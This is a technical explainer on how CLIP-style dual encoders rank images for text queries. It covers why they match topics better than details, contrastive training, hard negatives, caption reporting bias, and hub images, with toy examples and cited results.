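# Topical resemblance and query relevance in CLIP-style image retrieval

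## How CLIP ranks images, and how topical resemblance differs from relevance

Text-to-image retrieval finds images in a collection, called the gallery, from a description in ordinary language, called the query. Since 2021 the usual tool has been OpenAI's CLIP or a later model of the same design, such as Google's SigLIP. These models turn the query and each image into lists of numbers, or vectors, and a search engine ranks the images by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. The ranking is good at matching subject matter but much less reliable on details. For example, a search for a car with no traffic light in the picture can return a page of cars at traffic lights, which match the query's topic but not what the searcher asked for.

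### Two encoders and one score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which splits the image into patches. The text encoder is a Transformer that reads up to 76 word pieces and outputs its internal state at the end-of-text marker. A learned matrix for each encoder maps its output into a shared space, and rescaling the result to length one gives the embedding of the image or text. Training used 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and a contrastive loss, which pulled each image towards its own caption and away from other captions.

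CLIP's image and text encoders run independently, which is why models with this design are called dual encoders. The image encoder therefore summarises a photograph without any information about the query, and the same vector is used whether someone searches for the child in the picture, the ball or the brand of the shoes.

For a query with embedding t and an image with embedding v, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

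s = (t · v) / (|t| |v|) = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + … + t_d v_d

Here d is the number of dimensions, and the second equality holds because both vectors have length one. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In training, CLIP also multiplies every score by a learned factor, the temperature, which does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every image.

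Suppose the query is "a child playing soccer" and the embedding space has only three dimensions, the first for soccer, the second for children and the third for everything else. The numbers here are illustrative, and single dimensions of a real embedding rarely have a meaning that anyone could name. If the text encoder outputs (4, 3, 0), dividing by the vector's length of 5 gives the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Six images then rank as follows.

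| Image | Encoder output | At length one | Cosine with the query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boys' match on a school pitch | (8, 4, 1) | (0.89, 0.44, 0.11) | 0.978 |
| Adults' league match | (12, 5, 0) | (0.92, 0.38, 0) | 0.969 |
| Girl sitting on the touchline, ball in her lap | (3, 4, 0) | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.960 |
| Girl dribbling a ball between parked cars | (2, 2, 1) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.933 |
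| Boy eating pasta in a kitchen | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.360 |
| Empty office corridor | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.000 |

For the image of the girl among the cars, the sum is 0.8 × 0.667 + 0.6 × 0.667 + 0 × 0.333 = 0.933. The image of the adults' match has some weight on the child dimension because adult players look much like children running in shorts.

Rescaling to length one changes the order. With the encoder's raw outputs, the adults' match would come first, with 12.6 against 8.8 for the boys', because its vector is longer. But after rescaling, the parked cars lower the street scene's score because they take up part of the fixed length. Without them, the same scene, (2, 2, 0), would score 0.990 and rank first. The girl on the touchline isn't playing, but the toy space has no dimension for playing, so this doesn't lower her image's score. A real embedding has many more dimensions,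 but only experiments can show whether the encoders use them to represent such differences.

Real scores are also much lower than these. In one example from *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a study of queries that exclude an object, the top five images all scored around 0.15. Only the order of the scores matters for search, so a low score does not by itself mean a bad match.

### Why search engines work this way

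The main reason is that each query takes little computation. The image encoder runs once per image, in advance, and the search engine stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the search engine only has to run the text encoder and compute the dot product of the query vector with each image vector. *Pre-Execution Plan Selection for Approximate Vector Search* (2026) lists 768 dimensions for a mid-sized CLIP model (ViT-L/14) and 1,152 for SigLIP 2 So400m. At 768 dimensions and two bytes per number, a million images fill about 1.5 gigabytes, and scoring them all takes 768 million multiplications, a small amount of work for one graphics card.

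For larger galleries, search engines also use approximate nearest-neighbour search. An index groups nearby vectors in advance, and the engine searches only the groups near the query, so it may miss a few of the closest images. In *Thinking Fast and Slow*, Miech, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) point out that this makes search over billions of images practical, and that it works only because the score is a single dot product of two vectors computed independently. They contrast it with cross-attention models, which compare each word of the query with all the locations in the image. Those models are more accurate, but they have to run again for every pair of query and image, so one query against a million images would take a million runs. Miech and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of dual encoders to the simplicity of the dot product, which is also the reason they are fast.

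*Beyond Text* (2026) describes a product search system that encodes product images offline, in batches, and runs only CLIP's text encoder when a shopper types a query. The system handles roughly 2,000 queries a second on ordinary processors and answers 99% of them in under 100 milliseconds. *LARE* (2026) calls dual encoders the dominant paradigm for text-to-image retrieval but notes that they typically compress the whole image into a single vector.

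An index can return exactly the nearest images to a query even when those images are poor answers. *Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (2026) reports the same problem in text search, using 8.8 million passages with embeddings from a Gemini model. Some of a query's nearest neighbours were irrelevant to it, and most of these irrelevant passages lay at nearly the same distance from the query. The paper concludes that it makes no sense to penalise an index for returning one irrelevant passage in place of another.

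### Topical resemblance and relevance

Information retrieval researchers have debated the meaning of "relevant" since the 1950s. *Relevance reconsidered* (Saracevic, 1996) distinguishes five kinds of relevance. System relevance is whatever an algorithm infers, such as CLIP's cosine similarity between a query and an image. Topical relevance is a match between the subject of the query and the subject of the item, judged by "aboutness". Situational relevance, or utility, is usefulness for the searcher's task or decision. Cognitive relevance is the fit with what the searcher already knows and needs to know, and motivational relevance concerns the searcher's goals and satisfaction. Saracevic argued that these kinds depend on one another and that none is the only one that counts.

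Evaluations still have to choose a definition of relevance. The best-known evaluations are those of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, at which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has human assessors judge what search systems return. NIST's *Data* (2000), the web page that accompanies the judgments, gives a working definition: a document is relevant if somebody writing a report on the topic would use any information from it, however little. This requires more than being on topic, though how much more depends on the assessors' instructions. *Test Collections*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, reproduces one such instruction, for a topic on petroleum exploration near the Falkland Islands, which rules out documents about exploration in continental South America. An assessor would have to mark an article on oil exploration in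 mainland Argentina as not relevant, even though it shares the topic's industry, activity and region.

TREC later gave such near misses their own grade. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-point scale whose second-lowest grade, "Related", is for a passage that seems related to the query but does not answer it. For yes-or-no judgments, the organisers counted "Related" as irrelevant for passages but relevant for whole documents.

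An image's topic and its use can differ widely. Yang, Lassance and colleagues (2023) object in *AToMiC* that research on CLIP-style models relies mostly on collections such as COCO, in which each everyday photograph has five human-written captions that describe the scene literally ("a man on a bicycle riding next to a train"). They built their test collection from Wikipedia and treat an image as relevant if it would be appropriate to attach to a given section of an article. One of their examples is a caption about Larry at the door of 10 Downing Street, his official residence, which doesn't say that Larry is a cat.

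Yang, Lassance and colleagues report in *TREC2023 AToMiC Overview* that assessors then graded images for this task as non-relevant, relevant but not ideal, or a good match. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards good matches near the top of the list, the best plain CLIP baseline reached 0.21. A baseline that ignored the pixels and matched the section's words against the images' existing captions reached 0.41. Some of that gap has causes other than the cosine, since Wikipedia sections are often longer than CLIP's text encoder can process, and captions contain names that the images don't show.

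For studying the failures of CLIP-style models, a narrower definition of relevance than usefulness is more practical. An image is relevant to a query if it meets every condition the query states, regardless of whether it is beautiful, new to the searcher or free to reproduce. Topical resemblance is a weaker standard that requires only that the image share subjects, setting or style with the query. Two people looking at the same image can mostly agree on whether it is relevant in this narrow sense, though they may differ on whether a sixteen-year-old is a child or whether kicking a tin can down the road is soccer.

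The definition is easy to write down. Let the query state conditions c₁ to cₙ, and let φ(i, c) be 1 if condition c holds in image i and 0 if it does not. The image is relevant exactly when

φ(i, c₁) × φ(i, c₂) × … × φ(i, cₙ) = 1.

A product is zero if any factor is zero, but the cosine is a sum, so a large term can make up for a small one. In the toy ranking, the adults' match gets 0.738 of its 0.969 cosine from the soccer dimension. That is enough to rank it above two pictures of children with a ball, even though it doesn't match the word "child".

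### Correct, confusing and irrelevant images

Kim and colleagues use queries of the form "X without Y", such as "a car is present but no traffic light", and divide the gallery into three sets. Correct images contain X but not Y, confusing images contain both, and irrelevant images lack X.

The same three categories apply to other queries if a confusing image is defined as one that shows the query's main content but breaks one of its conditions. For "a child playing soccer", the boys' match and the girl among the cars are correct. The adults' match and the girl on the touchline are confusing, as would be a photo of a child playing basketball in the same schoolyard. The boy with the pasta and the office corridor are irrelevant. The wording of an "X without Y" query identifies the main content, but here someone has to decide how much of the query an image must show to count as confusing rather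 than irrelevant, since the boy with the pasta is also a child. This choice matters little, because whether a search has worked depends on the distinction between correct images and all others.

A confusing image from a real search looks much like the toy ones. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri, 2026) gives the example query "A person in a grass field flying a kite". By image similarity alone, the closest photograph shows a person reaching for a Frisbee in tall grass, so it shares the person, the grass and a flying object with the query.

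Researchers have documented several kinds of failure on such images. Generic pictures can score well for all sorts of queries, and small details can be missed beside a large main subject. An image can also score well when it shows the query's colours or roles on the wrong objects, lacks one of the required objects, or contains an object the query excludes.

### Measuring the difference

The most common measure of a retrieval model is recall@k, the share of queries for which a correct image appears among the top k results. *FOTO* (2026), which describes a search engine for figures in astronomy papers, uses it in the usual form, with one target per query. Vo and colleagues report that six frozen dual encoders ranked the right photograph first for 44% to 55% of captions on a set of 2,500 COCO images. Index builders use "recall" differently, to mean the share of the true nearest neighbours that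 a fast index finds.

Recall@k depends on which images count as correct. In the toy gallery, recall@1 is 100% if any correct image will do, because the boys' match ranks first. If the benchmark's only target were the girl among the cars, the query would be a miss at k = 1, 2 and 3, and the boys' match would count as wrong. Once there is a hit, recall@k also doesn't depend on whether the other images in the top k are correct. Two of the top three images in the toy ranking are wrong, and recall@3 would be the same if they were right.

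AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. The result depends on which wrong images are used. In the toy example, both correct images outscore both irrelevant ones, so the AUC is 100%. Against the two confusing images, the boys' match outscores both but the girl among the cars scores below both, so the AUC is 50%.

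In a large gallery, AUC can be nearly perfect even when a model ranks confusing images above correct ones. Suppose a gallery has 10,000 images, of which 10 are correct, 10 are confusing and the rest are irrelevant, and a model ranks the confusing images first, then the correct ones, then the irrelevant ones. Each correct image ranks above 9,980 of the 9,990 wrong images, so the AUC is 99.9%, but the first ten results are all wrong and recall@10 is zero. Without the ten confusing images, the same model would have a perfect AUC and a correct image in first place.

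Ordinary test galleries contain few confusing images. Kim and colleagues note that in an unfiltered gallery, such as 5,000 COCO photographs, the object a query excludes seldom appears with the object it requires, so a model that ignores the exclusion still does well. They therefore built COCO-Confusion, a benchmark whose galleries contain only correct and confusing images. The five scores of about 0.15 come from this benchmark, where the So400m version of SigLIP 2 scored five images for the query about the car and the traffic light. All five images contained a traffic light.

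Photo collections don't reliably contain such cases, so researchers also make or pick them. A hard negative is a wrong caption or image that differs from the right one in one respect. A hard negative caption is also called a foil. For the photo of the boys' match, "an adult playing soccer" and "a child playing basketball" are both foils. The test is usually a forced choice, which the model passes if it scores the right caption above the foil. Random guessing would be right half the time.

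A model can pass such a test and still rank images badly, or the reverse. With t for the right caption, t′ for the foil, v for the right image and v′ for a confusing one, the caption test requires t · v > t′ · v, whereas image search requires t · v > t · v′. The two inequalities share only the term t · v, so neither implies the other.

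## What contrastive training rewards

The leading explanation for why CLIP matches topics better than details is its training task. In each training batch, the encoders have to match every image with its own caption. The only wrong captions they have to reject are those of the other images in the batch, so the difficulty of the task depends on those captions.

### The loss function

Take a batch of N image-caption pairs. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, so that s_ii is the score of a true pair, and let τ be the temperature. The loss for image i is

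loss(image i) = −ln [ exp(s_ii / τ) / ( exp(s_i1 / τ) + … + exp(s_iN / τ) ) ]

The numerator depends only on the score of the image's own caption. The denominator sums the same quantity over all N captions, including the right one, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability the model assigns to the right caption. The negative logarithm turns a probability of 1 into a loss of 0 and a probability of one half into a loss of 0.69.

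The temperature τ controls how much a gap between two cosines affects the loss, since dividing by a smaller τ widens the gap. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and learned it during training. They capped 1/τ, which multiplies every score, at 100, so τ could not fall below 0.01.

The loss for a caption has the same form, except that the sum runs over the N images. CLIP's total loss is the average over all images and all captions, which is why it is called symmetric. The image terms train the model to pick the right caption for an image, while the caption terms train it to pick the right image for a caption, which is the task in image search.

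### A worked batch

Suppose a photo shows a red cube to the left of a blue ball, and the batch contains its caption and three unrelated ones. The right caption scores 0.30, the others each score 0.12, and τ is 0.01. The last column shows the result when the batch also contains the colour-swapped caption and the model scores it the same as the right one.

| Caption | Cosine | Probability without the swapped caption | Probability with it |
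| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A red cube left of a blue ball | 0.30 | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| Each of three unrelated captions | 0.12 | 15 in a billion | 8 in a billion |
| A blue cube left of a red ball | 0.30 | not in the batch | 0.5 |

The loss is ln(1 + 3e⁻¹⁸), or about 5 in 100 million, without the swapped caption and ln 2, or about 0.69, with it. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the batch without it would have a loss of 0.21, so training can also reduce the loss on an easy batch just by lowering the temperature.

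As the loss shrinks, so does the gradient, the signal that updates the model. Training pushes each wrong caption away from the image in proportion to its probability in the table, so it pushes the swapped caption about 66 million times harder than an unrelated one. A gap of only 0.046 between the cosines of the two cube captions would bring the loss down to 0.01.

But random batches seldom contain a swapped caption. A full CLIP batch has 32,768 pairs, and if all 32,767 wrong captions scored 0.12, the loss would still be only 0.0005. If exactly one of CLIP's 400 million training captions were the colour-swapped sentence, the two pairs would land in the same random batch about once in 12,200 passes through the data. Radford and colleagues made 32 passes, so the collection would need about 380 such captions for the image to share a batch with one, on average, once during training. Sammani, Chamiti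 and colleagues (2026) also note, in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, that even very large batches rarely contain captions with the same content but different structure.

In *Which Negatives Matter?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the loss approaches zero. They fine-tuned Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, on photographs with human descriptions averaging 123 words, in batches of 128. Within the first pass through the data, the loss was below 0.001 on 80% of the batches they measured. Over ten passes, the gradient was numerically zero in 47% of measurements. Yet the model still confused near-identical descriptions. The loss would fall more slowly in training from scratch, because Long-CLIP could already tell most scenes apart before fine-tuning.

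### Retrieval with shuffled words

If topic alone nearly satisfies the training objective, a model should still find the right images when a caption's words are out of order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, using the standard test sets of COCO (5,000 photographs) and Flickr30k (1,000). They scrambled the captions in five ways. One was to shuffle all the words, and another was to shuffle only the nouns and adjectives, which can turn "a blue ball behind a green chair" into "a green ball behind a blue chair". In separate runs, they kept the captions intact, cut each image into four rows, four columns or nine tiles, and shuffled the pieces. They ran each test three times with different random orders, on CLIP and on three other models, BLIP, X-VLM and FLAVA, whose training also included a contrastive loss.

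The table gives text-to-image recall@1 in per cent.

| Model | COCO, intact | COCO, all words shuffled | COCO, nine tiles shuffled | Flickr30k, intact | Flickr30k, all words shuffled | Flickr30k, nine tiles shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 30.1 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 59.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| BLIP | 63.5 | 50.5 | 48.8 | 86.9 | 77.0 | 73.9 |
| X-VLM | 61.0 | 45.0 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 70.8 | 72.8 |
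| FLAVA | 38.8 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 66.4 | 46.7 | 46.3 |

CLIP ranked the right COCO photo first for 30.1% of intact captions and for 20.5% of captions in which no word was in its original place. Random guessing would do so for 0.02%. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives, which attaches colours to the wrong objects, lowered the score to 24.4%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call these losses marginal, but the larger one is about a third of CLIP's original score. Some of each drop may also come from the unfamiliarity of scrambled text, which was rare in the training data.

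So on these test sets, the words in a caption carry most of the information that retrieval needs, whatever their order. Contrastive training is also a retrieval task, with the batch as the gallery, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that a model can do well at it without learning how words combine. Researchers use the term bag-of-words behaviour for a model that scores which concepts a caption names and ignores how the caption combines them.

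### NegCLIP

If the batch lacks captions that make word order matter, one remedy is to add them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in NegCLIP, a CLIP model (ViT-B/32) that they fine-tuned on COCO. For each caption, a program swapped two of its nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases to produce a hard negative. For example, "a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water" would become "a zebra eating grass and a horse drinking water". They also used CLIP to find each image's three nearest neighbours in the collection, and added one of them to the batch with its caption and a swapped version of that caption.

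With N images, N true captions and N swapped captions, the model compares each image with 2N captions. The swapped captions have no matching images, so the caption terms of the loss still use only the true captions. The swapped captions therefore train the model to pick the right caption for an image, and only the added neighbours give it harder practice at picking the right image for a caption.

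In one part of the ARO benchmark, the model has to pick the original COCO caption over four scrambled versions of it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. CLIP scored 46%, a version fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives scored 36%, and NegCLIP scored 86%. More contrastive training on good human captions had made CLIP less sensitive to word order, as one would expect if the loss didn't reward it. Recall@1 for text-to-image search on COCO rose from 30% to 42% with plain fine-tuning and to 41% with NegCLIP, so the large gap in word-order accuracy barely showed up in standard retrieval scores. NegCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet classification was 72%, down from CLIP's 75%.

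Training on hard negatives has drawbacks. NegCLIP trained on the same kinds of swaps that the test used, and *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that training on hard negatives often harms performance on natural data. The paper's model, C²LIP, trains on the individual concepts in a caption and improves the matching of attributes to objects without hard negatives. Liu and colleagues change the loss instead of the batch. They add a bonus to each wrong caption's score, equal to half its cosine with the right caption, so the right caption must outscore similar captions by a wider margin than unrelated ones. Combined with a second loss that matches words to image patches, this gave a text-to-image recall@1 of 88.3% on one set of detailed descriptions, against 84.7% for the best competing method.

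### What people leave out of captions

Hard negatives help only if the captions contain the details to be swapped, and people leave many details out of captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, call this reporting bias. They note that people are more likely to write "at the game today!" than a caption that counts the 37 people standing behind a field. They explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which speakers say what is relevant and no more than the listener needs. People would normally write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters.

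Kamath and colleagues searched captions for words that suggest a spatial relation, a count or an absence, then checked samples of 100 by hand, because a phrase like "right of" can be part of "right of way". They estimate that 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web images, describe a spatial relation that the image shows, and 1.7% give a count. Captions that state what is absent are about as rare as spatial ones. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of captions. In COCO, where paid annotators wrote the captions, 3.7% describe a spatial relation and 10.4% give a count.

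In the worked batch, a web caption for the photo might well be "wooden toys". That caption fits the colour-swapped photo equally well, so the model could not learn about left and right from it, whatever the negatives.

People leave spatial and temporal details out of captions mostly from habit, rather than because the details are hard to put into words. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. Under COCO's original instructions, 8 captions described a spatial relation and 2 placed the scene before or after some event. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 14 and 44. Requiring longer captions brought out only the kinds of detail people already tended to mention.

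Reporting bias explains the failures on position better than the failures on colour, because colour words are common in captions. But captions that name two objects and give the colour of each, such as "red cube, blue ball", are scarce.

### One score for the whole sentence

Even a complete caption teaches the model little about its separate parts, because for each image the loss uses only one similarity score per caption. If no other caption in the example batch mentions a cube, the word "cube" is enough to identify the right caption, and the loss is too small to teach the model much about "red", "left of" or "ball".

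In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) argue that this weak supervision is why adding a wrong detail to a correct description often raises CLIP's score. Their fine-tuning method, CS-CLIP, splits each caption into short units, such as "brown horse" or "horse near barn", and uses a language model to write an incorrect version of each, such as "white horse". It trains the model to score an image higher with each of its units than with the incorrect version or with units from other images in the batch. This extra loss has half the weight of the usual loss on whole captions, which includes NegCLIP-style negatives. Averaged over 16 tests of how well models handle combinations of words, CS-CLIP chose the right caption 57.8% of the time, 5.8 points more than CLIP. Search still uses one vector per image and compares it with the query by a single cosine.

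### Larger batches, better captions and the SigLIP loss

A larger batch is more likely to include a confusing caption. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that the performance of CLIP-style training degrades quickly in small batches, and that training typically uses batches of 16,000 pairs or more. For word order, though, the benefit grows slowly with batch size. In the calculation above, doubling the batch would halve the number of swapped captions the collection needs, from 380 to 190.

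Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) tested batch size directly in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on synthetic images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, rotation, thickness and two other attributes. They tested whether each model preferred the true caption to one with an attribute swapped between two digits, so guessing would score 50%. In one version of the data, they matched the number of objects and attributes in the images and captions to what they had found in 100 real web images. In the "ideal" version, every image had two digits, every caption described both with about 3.5 attributes each, and no digit stood out as the main subject.

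| Training data | Batch size | Embedding size | Accuracy across the six attributes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50–54% |
| Realistic | 256 | 32 | 50–55% |
| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 50–74% |
| Realistic, with NegCLIP's swapped captions | 16 | 32 | 55–77% |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 62–95% |
| Ideal | 256 | 256 | 98–100% |

So the architecture and loss allow a model to learn which attribute goes with which object, at least for digits on a black grid, if the captions reward it. Accuracy fell again with more than about 3.5 attributes per object. Gurung and colleagues suspect that a long enough list of attributes identifies an image even if the model doesn't know which digit each one belongs to. If so, the models learned to tie attributes to objects only when the list alone could not identify the image.

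Better captions also help on real photographs, but less. In *Long Story Short*, Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva (2025) fine-tuned CLIP with the ordinary contrastive loss on long machine-written captions that closely described their images. Its score on SugarCrepe++, which tests whether a model scores paraphrases of the correct caption above an incorrect one, rose from 53.3% to 61.8%. That is close to NegCLIP's 63.7%, though the fine-tuning used no hard negatives. Two models that combined hard negatives with poorly grounded captions scored 44.0% and 51.3%, below CLIP itself, though they also updated only some of the model's parameters. Machine-written captions do not always help. *SuperCLIP* describes an experiment in which CLIP performed worse when richer machine-written captions replaced all of the original web captions.

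More data of the usual kind does not seem to fix the problem. Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on between 80 million and two billion pairs. On a four-way choice between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of", models of every size scored between 26% and 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Counting did improve with scale, but they estimate that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

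SigLIP changes the loss to treat each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains. Each pair's score x is the cosine similarity times a learned scale, plus a learned constant. A true pair has the loss ln(1 + e⁻ˣ) and a wrong pair ln(1 + eˣ). If the right caption and its colour-swapped version get the same x, the two losses add up to at least 2 ln 2, about 1.39, so SigLIP also penalises the tie. But the wrong pairs still come from the batch, as *Cross the Gap* (2025) notes, so this penalty applies only when the batch contains the swapped caption.

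*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tested 20 CLIP and SigLIP models on generated images with controlled colours and positions. The SigLIP models did better, but both families failed in the same ways. The two families were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much of SigLIP's advantage comes from its loss function.

### The argument and its weak step

The explanation can be set out in five steps:

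1. The loss for an image is close to zero once its own caption beats every other caption in the batch by a margin that is large compared with the temperature.
2. Random batches almost never contain two captions that name the same things in different arrangements.
3. A model that registers only which concepts a caption names can therefore bring the loss close to zero.
4. Once the loss is close to zero, the gradient is too weak to teach the model much else.
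5. So CLIP registers which concepts a query names and ignores how the query combines them.

The first step is arithmetic, the second is hard to dispute for web data, and the shuffling experiment supports the third. But the conclusion doesn't follow from these, because a model might not use a shortcut even when it is sufficient. It might learn something about arrangement on the way to a low loss. The fourth step is also less secure for training from scratch than for fine-tuning. Many web captions are too vague to identify their image, so the loss stays well above the figures in the worked batch and some gradient remains.

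CLIP appears to learn more than the shortcut requires. Its recall@1 on COCO fell by a third when the words were out of order, whereas a pure bag-of-words model's would not have changed. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) used simple classifiers to predict each object's attributes from CLIP's embeddings of rendered scenes. On text embeddings, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, regardless of the number of objects. On image embeddings, their accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, still well above chance.

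If each encoder keeps the information about which object is red, training may have failed mainly to align that information between the two. Search results would be much the same as if the encoders had lost it, because a search engine computes only the cosine between the embeddings. But the model would be easier to repair, because realigning two embeddings is a smaller job than training the encoders to represent the information in the first place.

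## Generic images and overlapping scores

CLIP is often criticised for favouring generic pictures. In *Re-ranking the Context for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Mortaheb, Khojastepour and colleagues (2025) write that CLIP tends to give generic content high scores even when it is irrelevant to the query. They study systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved pictures, so a highly ranked wrong picture can affect the answer. For the query "a child playing soccer", they expect CLIP to give high scores to photos of any child or any soccer scene. This example is only an illustration, and their experiment measures something else.

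### Scores for true and false statements

Mortaheb and colleagues computed CLIP's score for 4,000 image-statement pairs, made from 2,000 images with one true and one false statement each. They looked for the score threshold that best separated true statements from false ones. For comparison, they scored the same pairs with their own relevance model, a vision-language model that takes a statement and an image together as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They had trained it on 121,000 other images with statements of the same kind.

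| | CLIP | Trained relevance model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of scores | about 0.13 to 0.35 | 0 to 1 |
| Gap between the mean scores of true and false statements | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Best accuracy with a single threshold | about 0.65 (at 0.2) | about 0.88 (at 0.75) |

Random guessing would be right half the time. Some of the relevance model's lead over CLIP must come from its training on statements like those in the test, because CLIP had no such training.

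CLIP's accuracy in separating true statements from false ones depends on the gap between the two groups' average scores relative to the scatter within each group. The narrow range of the scores is harmless in itself. Subtracting 0.13 from every score and dividing by 0.22 would spread them from 0 to 1, and the best accuracy would still be 0.65. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.03 and an accuracy of 0.65 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is larger than the gap.

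Some of that scatter has nothing to do with whether a statement is true. Any table of scores splits exactly into three parts:

s(t, v) = a(t) + b(v) + m(t, v)

Here a(t) is the average score of query t over all images. The image's offset, b(v), is its average score over all queries minus the overall average. The remainder, m(t, v), is specific to the pair. The two statements about one image share the same b(v), so a forced choice between them would cancel it. A single threshold for 2,000 different images doesn't, so CLIP might do better than 65% on the forced choice.

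The shared offset also prevents the test from supporting the claim about generic images. If a generic image scores high with every text, its true and false statements both score high, and the test shows only more overlap between their scores. The result shows that CLIP separates true text from false text poorly. Testing whether generic images outrank others requires comparing different images for the same query, or counting which images are retrieved for many queries.

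### Conformity

"Generic" also needs a definition. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, propose one that they call conformity, an item's mean cosine with all the other items in a representative set. For N image embeddings, the conformity of image j is

C(v_j) = [ sum of cos(v_j, v_k) over all k ≠ j ] / (N − 1)

Conformity was computed for the COCO validation images with a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. High-conformity images showed scenes that could be found anywhere, while low-conformity ones often showed distinctive people or objects. Among sketches from another collection, the high-conformity ones were simpler and cleaner.

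Conformity turns out to be almost the same thing as closeness to the average image. Levi and Gilboa worked with the encoder's raw outputs, before the rescaling to length one. These lie at nearly the same distance R from their mean vector m, which is itself far from the origin. An image's deviation from m is also nearly at right angles to m, so every raw vector has about the same length, √(|m|² + R²). With equal lengths, averaging the cosines amounts to taking one cosine with the mean:

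C(v_j) ≈ cos(v_j, m) × |m| / √(|m|² + R²)

For images, |m| and R are nearly equal, so the factor is about 0.7. The paper's main text gives the inverse, about 1.4, and its appendix notes the reversal. On COCO, the correlation between conformity and the cosine with the mean was 0.9998.

Levi and Gilboa attribute this layout to the training task. An image of a common scene often shares a batch with other images' captions that fit it about as well as its own, and the loss treats those captions as wrong. Placing the image near the mean gives it similar scores with all captions, which limits the penalty. To test this, they shifted the image embeddings step by step towards the origin. The loss fell for pairs that CLIP already matched correctly and rose for pairs it got wrong, and the total loss was lowest near the embeddings' trained position.

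A single mean may be too simple a picture, though. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, describe the embeddings as many clusters on a sphere, after a transformation that evens out their spread in different directions. The density at a point u is

p(u) = π₁ f(u; μ₁, κ₁) + … + π_K f(u; μ_K, κ_K)

where each f is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. It is proportional to exp(κ μ · u), with μ as the centre of the cluster and κ as its tightness. The weight π is the cluster's share of the data. One test used captions on common and rare topics. A model with one centre gave the common ones higher likelihoods, with an AUC of 78%. The mixture brought this down to 58%, close to the 50% that would mean no bias against rare topics. So an image can be far from the overall mean and still be typical of its own region.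 A standard shot of a soccer match, for example, might lie close to a great many soccer queries without being close to the average query.

Conformity also compares images with images, whereas a text search compares images with text. CLIP puts images and text in separate regions, and Levi and Gilboa could tell COCO images from captions perfectly using only two of the 512 coordinates. For search, the relevant quantity is an image's mean cosine with the queries, which *NeighborRetr* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses as a measure of centrality. If t̄ is the average query embedding, an image with embedding v has an average score of t̄ · v. Each image therefore has a fixed advantage or handicap that depends on its direction relative to the average query and is the same for every search.

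### Hubs in text-to-image search

If these advantages are large, the same images should appear in the results for many queries. The k-occurrence of an image is the number of queries that have it among their top k results. The average k-occurrence depends only on k and the numbers of queries and images. With 25,000 captions as queries, 5,000 images and k = 10, it is 50 for any model. Researchers call an image with a count far above the average a hub, and one that appears in few or no result lists an anti-hub. They usually summarise the counts by their skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few images have very high counts.

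Lin and colleagues counted how often each image appeared in plain CLIP's top 15 results on ECCV Caption, a version of the COCO test set with more of the matching pairs labelled. The counts had an extremely long tail, and many images hardly ever appeared. Images that matched the queries tended to have fairly low counts, while most of the images with the highest counts didn't match.

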